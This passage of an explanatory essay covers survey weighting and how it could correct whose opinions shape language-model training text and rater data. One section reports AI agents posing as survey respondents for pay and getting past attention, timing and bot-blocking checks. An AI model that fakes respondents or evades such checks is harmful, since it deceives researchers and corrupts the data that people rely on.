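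Weighting raised Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote from 42.9 percent to 49.7 percent, according to Runestone Academy. Applied state by state, it gave him 26 states and 276 electoral votes, so the magazine would have named the right winner using simple arithmetic and data it already had. But Roosevelt's actual share was 62.5 percent, so weighting removed only about a third of the error.

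The likely reason is that even among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who had turned against the New Deal were more eager to reply. Some people may also have misreported their 1932 vote.

Chance and colleagues tried another remedy, first suggested in 1932, which subtracts a poll's error at the previous election from its current result. For 1928, this halved the typical state's error in the gap between the top two candidates, from 12 points to 6. For 1932 it overcorrected, and for 1936 it moved only 35 electoral votes to Roosevelt. States' errors in 1932 were only weakly correlated with their errors in 1936 (0.30). Similarly, a correction based on the bias of web text at one time may not work later.

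### How much bias weighting removes

Elections make weighting look better than it generally is, because past votes predict future ones so well. In the 2018 Pew study, Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on a wider range of subjects. They compared results from more than 30,000 interviews in three opt-in panels with government and other high-quality surveys on 24 questions, such as whether people smoked, owned a home or had volunteered.

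They weighted the answers in two ways. One used only demographic traits (age, sex, race, education and region). The other added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians.

| Weighting | Average error, all 24 questions | Average error, political engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Demographic traits | 7.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Demographic and political traits | about 6.2 points | 10.6 points |

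Even the best procedure removed only about 30 percent of the bias, leaving an average error of 6 points. The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding the political traits reduced the error by a further 1.4 points on average, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The political traits helped most on political questions, such as whether people had voted, but made estimates about personal finances slightly less accurate.

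Larger samples hardly reduced the error. With raking on both sets of traits, the average error was 6.3 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews, while the calculated margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, because it needs a separate model for each question. Building separate models is practical for an election, but less so for a corpus containing opinions on thousands of subjects. A single set of weights could be used for every subject, but it would work well for some and badly for others. For example, weights based on party might correct the opinions on taxes but not those on what children owe their parents.

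### When opinion affects who answers

To test whether selection is ignorable, Bailey ran an experiment in a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an American online panel. About half of the members, chosen at random, received political questions in the usual way, and 61 percent of them answered. The others first chose whether to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22 percent of them answered the political questions.

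Because the choice of subject was offered at random, the two halves should have started with the same opinions. If the people who chose politics hold different opinions from those who were simply given the political questions, willingness to answer must depend on opinion. Bailey uses the size of the difference to estimate the views of people who didn't answer at all.

| Opinion | Ordinary weighting | Bailey's estimate |
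|---|---|---|
| All adults: "absolutely certain" to vote | 75% | about 57% |
| White Midwesterners: approve of Donald Trump | 43% | 58% |
| Republicans: support the 2017 tax cut | 64% | 48% |
| Democrats: Black athletes should not kneel during the anthem | 20% | 36% |

Ordinary weighting and Bailey's method gave similar figures for Trump's approval nationally, but their figures differed widely within groups. Republicans who were keen to answer were more conservative than other Republicans, and keen Democrats were more liberal than other Democrats. Ordinary weighting can't fix this because it corrects the number of Republicans but still uses the keen ones to represent the rest.

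Bailey's method assumes that offering a choice of subjects discourages supporters and opponents equally. If the offer put off Trump's supporters more than his opponents, the estimate could be worse than the ordinary one. The margins of error are also wider, and there is no official count of approval to check the figures against. The turnout estimate is the most reassuring, since 57 percent is closer to typical midterm turnout than 75 percent is.

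People who write about politics online have made much the same choice as the 22 percent who picked politics from the list, so their text is likely to exaggerate the distance between the parties even after weighting by party and education. Bailey's correction can't be applied to existing text, because nobody encouraged a random half of the population to write.

### Polling Twitter accounts

The closest anyone has come to applying these corrections to web text is Cerina and Duch's *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), a study of tweets from before the 2020 American election. Language models and paid workers read each user's tweets and filled in a kind of survey form with the user's likely age, sex, income, education, state and voting intention. Cerina and Duch then applied MRP, dividing the population into 117,844 groups based on census data and the 2016 vote.

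Ordinary MRP wasn't enough, because people's political preferences affect which sites they join and how much they post there. Cerina and Duch added a correction, adapted from one that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng developed for samples with too many cases of one outcome. In simulations, the corrected method outperformed ordinary MRP and was often nearly as accurate as random sampling. For the real election, their state estimates were about as accurate as MRP estimates from an expensive academic survey and those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined many conventional polls.

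This was possible because the researchers had several things that a training corpus usually lacks. Tweets come with an account name, so the researchers could count each user once, no matter how much they wrote, and look for clues across all of that user's tweets. The question had only five possible answers, including staying at home. A person's 2016 vote strongly predicts their 2020 vote, and official results show how many people voted each way in 2016. The researchers could also check their estimates against the actual election result.

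The profiles are also guesses. The language models' guesses about users' traits agreed with the human raters' guesses, but both could be wrong in the same way. Even modest errors can undo much of a correction. In the graduate example, suppose that a program mislabels one graduate in ten as a nongraduate, regardless of their opinions. The supposed nongraduates now include 80 graduates, which raises the group's measured support from 40 percent to about 49. Weighting then lowers the overall estimate from 64 percent to 57 instead of 52. A program that guessed people's education partly from their opinions would distort the result in other ways, because the groups would then depend on the opinions the analyst was trying to measure.

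### Fake respondents and machine-written answers

Pollsters who use opt-in panels have a growing problem with the fourth condition, honesty. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports on an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults that included questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social network that doesn't exist. In all, 18 percent said yes to at least one of four such questions.

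Fake respondents distort estimates most when they claim to belong to a group that the sample underrepresents. Suppose that 50 of the 200 nongraduates in the earlier example are fake and always answer yes. They make up 5 percent of the sample and raise the unweighted estimate by 3 points, from 64 percent to 67. But each has a weight of 3, so they raise the weighted estimate by 9 points, from 52 percent to 61.

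Real surveys show a similar pattern. Mercer found that the trap questions were especially likely to catch people who claimed to be Hispanic or under 30, probably because fake respondents often claim these identities. In 2023, Pew Research Center had found that weighted opt-in samples had twice the average error of probability-based panels. In Pew's breakdown by age, the opt-in samples' average error was 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over and 11.2 points for those aged 18 to 29.

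Removing fake respondents is difficult. Before any screening, 7 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many more yeses than honest people would give. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut this share to 1 percent. A commercial screening service cut it to 2 percent but flagged nearly half of all respondents. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records raised it to 12 percent, because many genuine respondents had refused to give their details. All three methods also made the survey overstate the Democratic vote slightly more, because fake respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump, and their answers had partly offset the overstatement.

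Machines can now produce such answers in bulk. About 1 percent of respondents in Mercer's November 2024 survey gave a written answer that looked machine-made, but the reviewers could recognise only those in an obvious style, and language models have become far more capable since then. The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes an artificial respondent built by a researcher named Westwood, who concluded that attention checks, timing checks and bot-blocking tests are increasingly ineffective against AI agents that can reason.

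If machines wrote some of a survey's answers, a developer who adjusted a model to match the survey would partly be matching it to other models.

Surveys that choose their own respondents are much less exposed to people using AI to cheat for money. Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, from May 2026, estimates that someone using five AI accounts to fill in opt-in surveys all day might make $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, allows each person one account and sends fewer than two surveys a month. A member who had a chatbot answer every survey would make about $22 a month.

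## Weighting the training text

A developer could post-stratify a corpus by multiplying each document's part of the training loss by a weight:

L(w) = −(1/W) Σ w(d) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The inner sum runs over the tokens of document d and the outer sum over all the documents. W is the total weight of all the tokens. If the author of document d belongs to group g, the weight is

w(d) = g's share of the population / g's share of the tokens.

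Machine-learning researchers call this *importance weighting*. Developers usually show the model some documents more often than others instead, which has the same effect on average.

### What the weights would change

In the earlier two-group example, each group is half the population. Group A supplies 80 percent of the tokens and supports a policy 70 percent of the time, while group B supplies 20 percent and supports it 30 percent of the time. A's documents get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and B's get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If a prompt is equally typical of both groups, weighting lowers an ideal model's support from 62 percent to 50 percent, the true figure.

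The weights do much less when the prompt contains clues about who is writing.

| Prompt | Chance that the writer is in A, before and after weighting | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both groups | 80%, 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 20 times as common in A | 98.8%, 95.2% | 69.5% | 68.1% |
| 20 times as common in B | 16.7%, 4.8% | 36.7% | 31.9% |
| States that the writer is in A | 100%, 100% | 70% | 70% |

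A prompt in group A's style already makes it nearly certain that the writer is in group A, so giving group B's text extra weight has little effect. Weighting therefore mainly affects plain questions that reveal little about the person asking. Poll questions are like this, but real users reveal a lot about themselves through their language, spelling and word choice.

As with polls, one set of weights can't suit every subject. Suppose B writes 20 percent of the corpus but only 5 percent of the text about immigration, and the two groups split on immigration as they do on the other policy. Unweighted support is then 68 percent. The weights above lower it only to 63 percent, because they correct for B's share of the whole corpus, not its share of the text about immigration.

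Group weights also leave heavy writers overrepresented within their own group. To count each author equally, a developer would have to divide each document's weight by the amount its author wrote, which requires knowing which documents share an author.

### Knowing who wrote what

The weighting formula requires a group for every document, but many documents have no individual author to assign to one. About three quarters of the sites in the *AboutMe* study belonged to organisations, to which personal traits such as age and religion don't apply. An encyclopedia article may have hundreds of editors. A developer could give such pages a weight of 1 and reweight only text in which individuals express opinions. That would limit the damage to the model's general knowledge, but companies, newspapers and governments would keep their influence.

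The developer would have to guess anonymous writers' traits from their text, and wrong guesses would undo part of the correction, as with the Twitter profiles. If a program assigned one in ten of each group's documents to the other group, weighting would lower support only from 62 percent to about 56 percent, because nearly a third of the text labelled as B's would be A's.

Guessing traits also puts writers at risk. To weight by religion or politics, a developer would have to build a file linking millions of people to traits that many of them never disclosed. A leak could expose someone who wrote under a false name to keep those traits private. European Union law prohibits processing data that reveal people's political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. A developer could reduce the risk by discarding the guesses after computing the weights, but would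 still have to make them first.

Population shares are easier to find, since censuses count people by age, sex and education, and surveys cover religion and politics. But the census and survey categories have to match the ones used to label the text. A program that labels writers "conservative" from their vocabulary may not pick out the people who call themselves conservative in a poll.

Even researchers who can question people directly find group membership hard to establish. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They thought no single trait was enough to show that someone belonged to a culture, so they looked at seven, including nationality, length of residence, main language and family background. Their estimates of a community's values also shifted when they used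 only some of its subgroups. If most of the Korean writers in a corpus are young, labeling every document correctly won't make their text representative of Korea.

### Groups with very little text

Weighting cannot add the views of people who have written nothing, and groups that have written little need very large weights. Tamil has about 85 million speakers, roughly 1 percent of the world's population, but makes up 0.049 percent of the pages in Common Crawl. Each Tamil page would have to count about 20 times for Tamil's share of the pages to match its speakers' share of the population.

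Repeating text this often harms the model. Muennighoff and colleagues, cited in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can make up to four passes over the same text with almost no harm, and that further repetition brings diminishing returns. Group B in the two-group example is just within this limit, since its text needs four times the weight of A's, but Tamil is far outside it. A developer who stopped at four passes would have to discard about four fifths of all other text to give Tamil its full share, and the model would lose much of what it could have learned from that text.

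Multiplying the loss by 20 takes less computing than showing the page 20 times, but it also makes each Tamil page's gradient 20 times as large, which makes training less stable. Neither method adds text from more writers. If 2,000 people wrote most of the Tamil text about some policy, the weighted corpus still relies mostly on their opinions to represent 85 million speakers.

### When a model needs weights

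Statisticians have studied whether weights are worth using even when they are known exactly. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered data in which some inputs are more common than in the population, but the relation between inputs and answers is the same. If the model is too simple to capture that relation, the best weight in large samples is an input's frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the data, which is also the weight survey statisticians use. For example, a straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights affect where it fits most closely.

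If the model can represent the relation exactly, unweighted training is best. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for many problems of this kind, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Large language models are extremely flexible, so it might seem that they don't need weights.

Shimodaira's result doesn't apply to a neutral prompt, because the prompt leaves out the writer's group. Supporters give 62 percent of the answers to it in the corpus but would give 50 percent in the population. The relation between input and answer therefore differs between the corpus and the population, and even a perfect model trained without weights would learn the wrong one. When the prompt states the group, the relation is the same in both, so Shimodaira's result applies and the weights change nothing in the last row of the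 table.

### Weights that fade

Experiments with neural networks also raised doubt about whether weighting has a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted animal more often. After 1,000 passes through the photographs, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

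Byrd and Lipton got the same result with text when they trained BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes. In the photograph experiments, a penalty on large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect. Removing examples of one animal, instead of reducing their weight, also had a lasting effect on the predictions.

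Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why the weights fade. Each photograph has one correct label, and a large network can eventually get every label right. After that, it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. Let m be the network's margin on an example, a measure of how confidently right it is. With one common type of loss, an example with weight w contributes

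w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters when margins are small, but margins keep growing during training, so a fixed 5.5 becomes negligible. Xu and colleagues proved that when a linear model can get every example right, weights change how fast training approaches the final solution but not the solution itself. They also proved that this no longer holds when the examples overlap and some errors are unavoidable, because the weights then determine the solution.

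*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the photograph experiment with weights of up to 128 and found that their effect had disappeared after about 230 passes. The weights continued to affect a simpler model trained on points that no straight line could separate, as the theory predicts. Vo also tested a case closer to the web-text problem, in which the mix within each class differed between training and testing. But all the models in that test ended at about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, so it provides little evidence about weighting.

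Pretraining is more like the overlapping case. If a sentence about the death penalty ends in "wrong" in some documents and "just" in others, no model can give both endings a probability of 1, so the weights on the documents determine the proportions it learns. Most text is also used only about once in pretraining, while the effect of weighting in the photograph experiments faded only after many more passes. Both facts suggest that the effect would last in pretraining, although the proofs concern much simpler models.

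The exception is text that the model sees many times. Nearly every long passage is unique, so a model can memorise how each one continues. The passages are then more like photographs with one correct label. This is most likely for groups with little text, because a developer would have to repeat their text most.

### The weighting developers already do

Developers already weight their training text, and changing the weights has large effects on what their models can do. This is the best evidence that weighting works at the scale of a language model. But developers choose the weights to make models more capable. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's aim as finding the mixture of sources that gives the lowest loss on a set of validation text. Under this definition, developers could make the mixture represent a population only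 through their choice of validation text.

The simplest methods rebalance languages. In *temperature sampling*, a language with share pᵢ of the text receives the share

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

of the training. When T is 1, the shares stay as they were, and larger values make them more equal. XLM-R and mT5, two multilingual models, used a T of 3.33. If one language supplied 99 percent of the text and another 1 percent, this would raise the smaller one to 20 percent. A related method, UniMax, divides training equally among languages but limits how often any text can repeat.

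Neither method accounts for how many people speak a language. Temperature sampling also never changes the order of the languages. Czech has more pages in Common Crawl than Arabic, so it would stay ahead at any temperature, although Arabic has 37 times as many speakers.

The method closest to a pollster's is DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. Reliable weights for whole texts are often impossible to estimate, because almost every text is unique, so DSIR works with word counts:

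1. Count the words and pairs of adjacent words in a target collection and in the raw corpus, sorting them into 10,000 bins.
2. Give each raw document a weight equal to the probability of its counts in the target divided by their probability in the raw corpus.
3. Draw documents at random, favouring those with high weights.

With Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR improved scores on a set of language-understanding tests by 2 to 2.5 percent over random selection and an older filter. The target could in principle be writing by a representative sample of people, but a developer would first have to collect that writing. Matching its word counts would also reproduce its subjects and style better than its opinions, because "I support the new tax" and "I oppose the new tax" have nearly the same counts. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that DSIR also favours short documents,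 because a typical document's score falls as it gets longer. This would arbitrarily favour some kinds of writers over others.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, weighted whole sources, such as Wikipedia or computer code, without choosing a target text. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the ordinary mixture.
2. Train a second small model, repeatedly raising the weight of the sources on which its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. Average the weights over the training run.
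3. Train the large model on the resulting mixture.

The second step looks for parameters θ and source weights α that solve

min over θ, max over α of Σ αᵢ × (loss of the new model on source i − loss of the reference model on source i).

This method protects the source the model is learning worst, measured by how much better the model could predict that source's text. It doesn't account for the size of the population behind the source, so it won't necessarily protect neglected groups.

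On the Pile, the method raised the share of general web text from 11 percent to 61 percent and cut that of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 percent to 0.4 percent. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests rose by 6.5 percentage points. When the researchers used a larger model in the second step, the biggest increase in share went to a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Whether Reddit users gained influence over the corpus therefore depended on model size, a technical setting unrelated to who they are. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can also swing widely during a run, and proposes a steadier method with a similar goal.

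More recent methods use many small training runs to decide how much text to take from each source or topic. The developers of OLMo 3 used one called Olmix. They trained small models on different mixtures, about three models for each source or topic, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's test results from its mixture. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted average on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions, while limiting how much text could be repeated. In tests with larger models, the method improved results by about 12 percent over mixing the sources in proportion to their size.

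*LinMix* (2026) simplifies the small runs by including each source either at its maximum share or not at all. This makes each source's effect easier to isolate, and the resulting mixtures did better on reasoning, code and mathematics than mixtures from earlier methods.

A developer could adapt this approach to opinions by replacing the test scores with the distance between each small model's answers and a poll. The developer could then choose a mixture without knowing who wrote any of the text. But a mixture might match the poll only because one source's bias cancelled another's, and the match might fail on questions outside the poll. Another problem is that small models often answer poll questions almost at random, and Olmix used models with 30 million parameters.

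Wu (2026) acknowledges in *Data Optimization for LLMs* that web text overrepresents majority views, but lists quality, difficulty, diversity and redundancy as the main properties by which developers judge data. Diverse text can still come from an unrepresentative group of people.

### Does more text in a language bring a model closer to its speakers?

Language is the best available test of demographic weighting, because a program can usually identify a text's language without guessing anything private about the author, and developers do change how much of each language they include. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) puts English at roughly 92 to 95 percent of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, so the share of other languages could rise considerably. If weighting works as the formula suggests, a model trained on more Arabic text should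 answer more like Arabic speakers.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) came close to testing this directly. It compared Llama 2 with AceGPT, which its developers made by training Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. The researchers gave each model descriptions of 303 people surveyed in Egypt and 303 Americans of the same age, sex, class, education and marital status, and had it answer 30 questions as each person. A score of 100 means that the model's answers always matched the real person's. The scores exclude questions on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed.

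| | Match with Egyptians, asked in English | Match with Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Match with Americans, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.1 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The extra Arabic training raised the match with Egyptians by nearly 5 points, but only when the researchers prompted the model in Arabic. This fits the idea that text from a group mainly affects a model's answers to prompts that resemble the group's writing. The match with Americans changed more, falling by 10 points, but AceGPT still matched Americans better than Egyptians. A third model of the same size, mT0, had learned from a more balanced mixture of languages, yet it scored below Llama 2 for both countries, averaged over the two prompt languages. Moving a model away from one population doesn't necessarily bring it closer to another. The models' post-training also differed, so the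 comparison can't isolate the effect of the training text.

Studies of other regional models are less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six models built for Indian languages and found that they matched Indian values and practices no better than global models, and sometimes worse. Wedgwood and colleagues tested regional models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted people's survey answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model's predictions tended to move in the wrong direction. These regional models are small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a lack of general ability may partly explain their poor results.

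In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people, then compared the share in favour of each proposal with the share in real surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, those better at a language matched its speakers more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and the models better at Dutch matched Dutch speakers less closely.

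Danish and Dutch are useful cases because most of their speakers live in one or two countries. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones when answering in Dutch, as were three in Danish and none in Portuguese. A model's skill in a language is only a rough guide to how much text in that language it was trained on, and the models' answers varied so much between runs that small effects would be hard to detect.

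Asking in the local language doesn't reliably bring out local opinion either. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that another model could usually identify the original language of an answer even after translation into English, because the answer drew on that language's culture. But answers that draw more on local culture aren't always more accurate. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, tested 26 models on surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match with the survey responses by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models built for Arabic got worse too. The researchers couldn't tell whether the drop came from weaker cultural knowledge in those languages or just weaker language skills.

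Other studies found mixed results from prompting models in local languages. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that local languages recovered 22 to 69 percent of the differences between societies that models had missed in English, depending on the model. However, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found a better match in English than in Spanish for Mexico and Chile. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that local languages made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Both companies could have crawled the same text, so these opposite shifts probably come from how each company selected its text or trained its model afterwards.

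No developer set a language's share to match its number of speakers, so these results don't show that weighting fails, but they do show that a text's language is a limited guide to whose opinions it contains. Spanish text comes from both Mexicans and Spaniards, and much Uyghur text comes from state media. Some text in smaller languages is translated from English and carries American opinions, so *Fluent but Foreign* calls for regional text that people originally wrote in the language.

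Later training can also dilute the effect of weighting. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes research that found a sharp decline in cultural content from one stage of post-training to the next, as data for specialised tasks came to dominate. A developer could give every language its proper share in pretraining and then use examples mostly from a few countries to teach the model how to answer.

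## Corrections after pretraining: raters, survey data and adjusted outputs

Developers can recruit and question the people they pay to judge a model's answers, which they can't do with the people who wrote old web pages. They can therefore weight the judgments without guessing who made them. Getting this stage right matters because a small set of examples can change a model's default opinions, and OLMo 3's post-training data leaned further left than its web text.

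### A second self-selected sample

Raters are volunteers, like members of an opt-in panel. They have signed up with a labelling firm or a website that pays for small tasks, and most of them have to read English. There may also be very few of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 raters for HH, a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. HH contains 169,352 comparisons between pairs of replies, so each rater made about 1,470 on average. If each rater always took the same side on an issue, the comparisons would record only 115 opinions on it. The dataset also doesn't show which rater made which choice, so nobody can reweight it now.

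For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In Britain and the United States, Prolific supplied samples of 300 people matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places.

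Participants first described their backgrounds and values, then had about six conversations with language models. Some conversations were on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial issue. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant scored each reply from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers gave no rules about what makes a reply good, because they wanted to record differences of opinion. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and each score is linked to the participant's anonymous profile.

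The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a newer dataset of values from several countries, criticises PRISM for its Western skew. The British and American samples make up 40 percent of PRISM's participants, while the two countries have about 5 percent of the world's people. Anyone can use the participants' profiles to correct this, by weighting each person in those samples by 0.125 (0.05/0.4) and everyone else by about 1.58 (0.95/0.6). By Kish's formula, this weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,500 to about 990, before any adjustment for the other countries, and it cannot make up for the absence of people who speak no English.

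### Different raters, different winners

PRISM shows that the choice of raters can change which models rank higher. Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten models were hard to tell apart with only 100 raters.

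The PRISM paper also compared its results with those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. The two groups of raters differed, but they also talked to the models about different topics. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often ask for help with tasks such as coding, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics.

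A simulation tested how well models chosen by one group of raters suit other people. The researchers drew 100 Americans from the sample, found the model that those 100 rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models with slightly better average scores across the whole sample, but people who weren't white were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

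Americans preferred even the most popular model's reply only 45 percent of the time when they saw it beside replies from three other models. Representative raters can make the choice of a single model fairer, but that model still won't suit everybody.

### The replies on offer

Raters can choose only among the replies they see. If a grieving rater wants a reply that draws on their faith, but all the replies shown are secular, the data will record a preference for a secular one. This is like coverage error, except that opinions are missing from the options rather than people from the sample.

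Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four replies. The researchers had prepared one balanced reply and two that favored opposing values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, or personal freedom and security. The fourth was Llama 3.3's ordinary reply.

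People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies favoured secular reasoning and self-expression. The range of these replies covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people. A set of four replies from one model included a traditional reply 15 percent of the time and one that emphasised security 30 percent of the time. Recruiting more conservative raters would not help much if they never saw a conservative reply.

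The researchers raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent by asking one model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values".

A further experiment tested whether the variety of replies mattered for training. GPT-4o acted as the rater, picking whichever reply to PRISM's opening messages better fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies hardly moved towards that value, beating their original versions about as often as chance would predict. Models fine-tuned on the varied replies beat their original versions about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o also graded the results, and it made mistakes on 14 to 22 percent of hand-labelled pairs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the replies on offer but doesn't measure how well the method captures real people's preferences.

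Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters came from a labelling platform, not from the survey's 15,000 respondents. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnic group, but not by education.

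### Asking the public about a model's rules

Some developers ask the public about the rules a model should follow. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, ran one such exercise in June 2023, and OpenAI committed to responding to the results. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how 1,000 Americans, chosen to be demographically representative, ranked possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe. They could also add their own endings.

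OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise about the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, and ranked four replies to each prompt. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges introduced selection bias.

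Few people would read the whole Model Spec, so OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is weaker evidence of public support than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and had previously trained the ranking model on human preferences. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's fairly often whatever the document contained.

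OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest. The public therefore had some influence over the rules, but OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether they approved of the results. A person's choice between two replies also provides little evidence of wider effects, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political persuasion, which the company considered in its review.

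### Weighting raters by copying their answers

Once a developer knows who its raters are, it can post-stratify them. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple way to do this, called Population-Aligned Instance Replication:

1. Divide the raters into groups and give each group its post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same number, so that they are close to whole numbers.
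3. Round each weight, and include each rater's answers that many times in the training data.

In the main test, half the population was type A and half was type B, who were more likely to call a tweet offensive. Six A raters and three B raters judged each tweet. The weights are therefore 0.5/(6/9), or 0.75, for A and 0.5/(3/9), or 1.5, for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so the method copies each B answer once, giving six answers of each type. The copies add no new people, and by Kish's formula the nine weighted raters give as much precision as eight equally weighted ones.

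The raters were simulated. The researchers took 3,000 real tweets that people had already labelled and calculated the share who found each one offensive. They used this share as a probability, lowering it for A raters and raising it for B raters by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on answers from a balanced set of raters, two unbalanced sets and the corrected set.

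They measured *calibration* as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who had called it offensive. Models trained on unbalanced raters had larger gaps, which grew as the two types of rater differed more. The corrected data almost eliminated this extra error. The models' accuracy in giving each tweet a yes-or-no label hardly differed among the four sets.

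Suppose that a population is split equally between two types of people, and that 50 percent of type A and 90 percent of type B find a tweet offensive. The population figure is then 70 percent. If a sample has twice as many A raters as B raters, the figure drops to about 63 percent. The majority label is still "offensive", so an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the error, but a developer who wants to represent the population's range of opinion needs the right proportion.

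For hate speech, the corrected data gave no clear improvement in calibration or accuracy. Over part of the range, even the balanced raters produced worse calibration than the unbalanced ones. This suggests that the measure was unreliable for such a rare label, which made up only about 17 percent of the total. When the data included only tweets on which 40 to 60 percent of people agreed, the correction showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

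The simulation also made weighting easier than it is in practice. Type A raters by design resembled type A people in the population, so selection was ignorable. With real raters, a developer has to find out which traits matter, and some raters lie about their traits to qualify for paid tasks. Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to choose the traits before collecting any labels.

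### Training on survey answers

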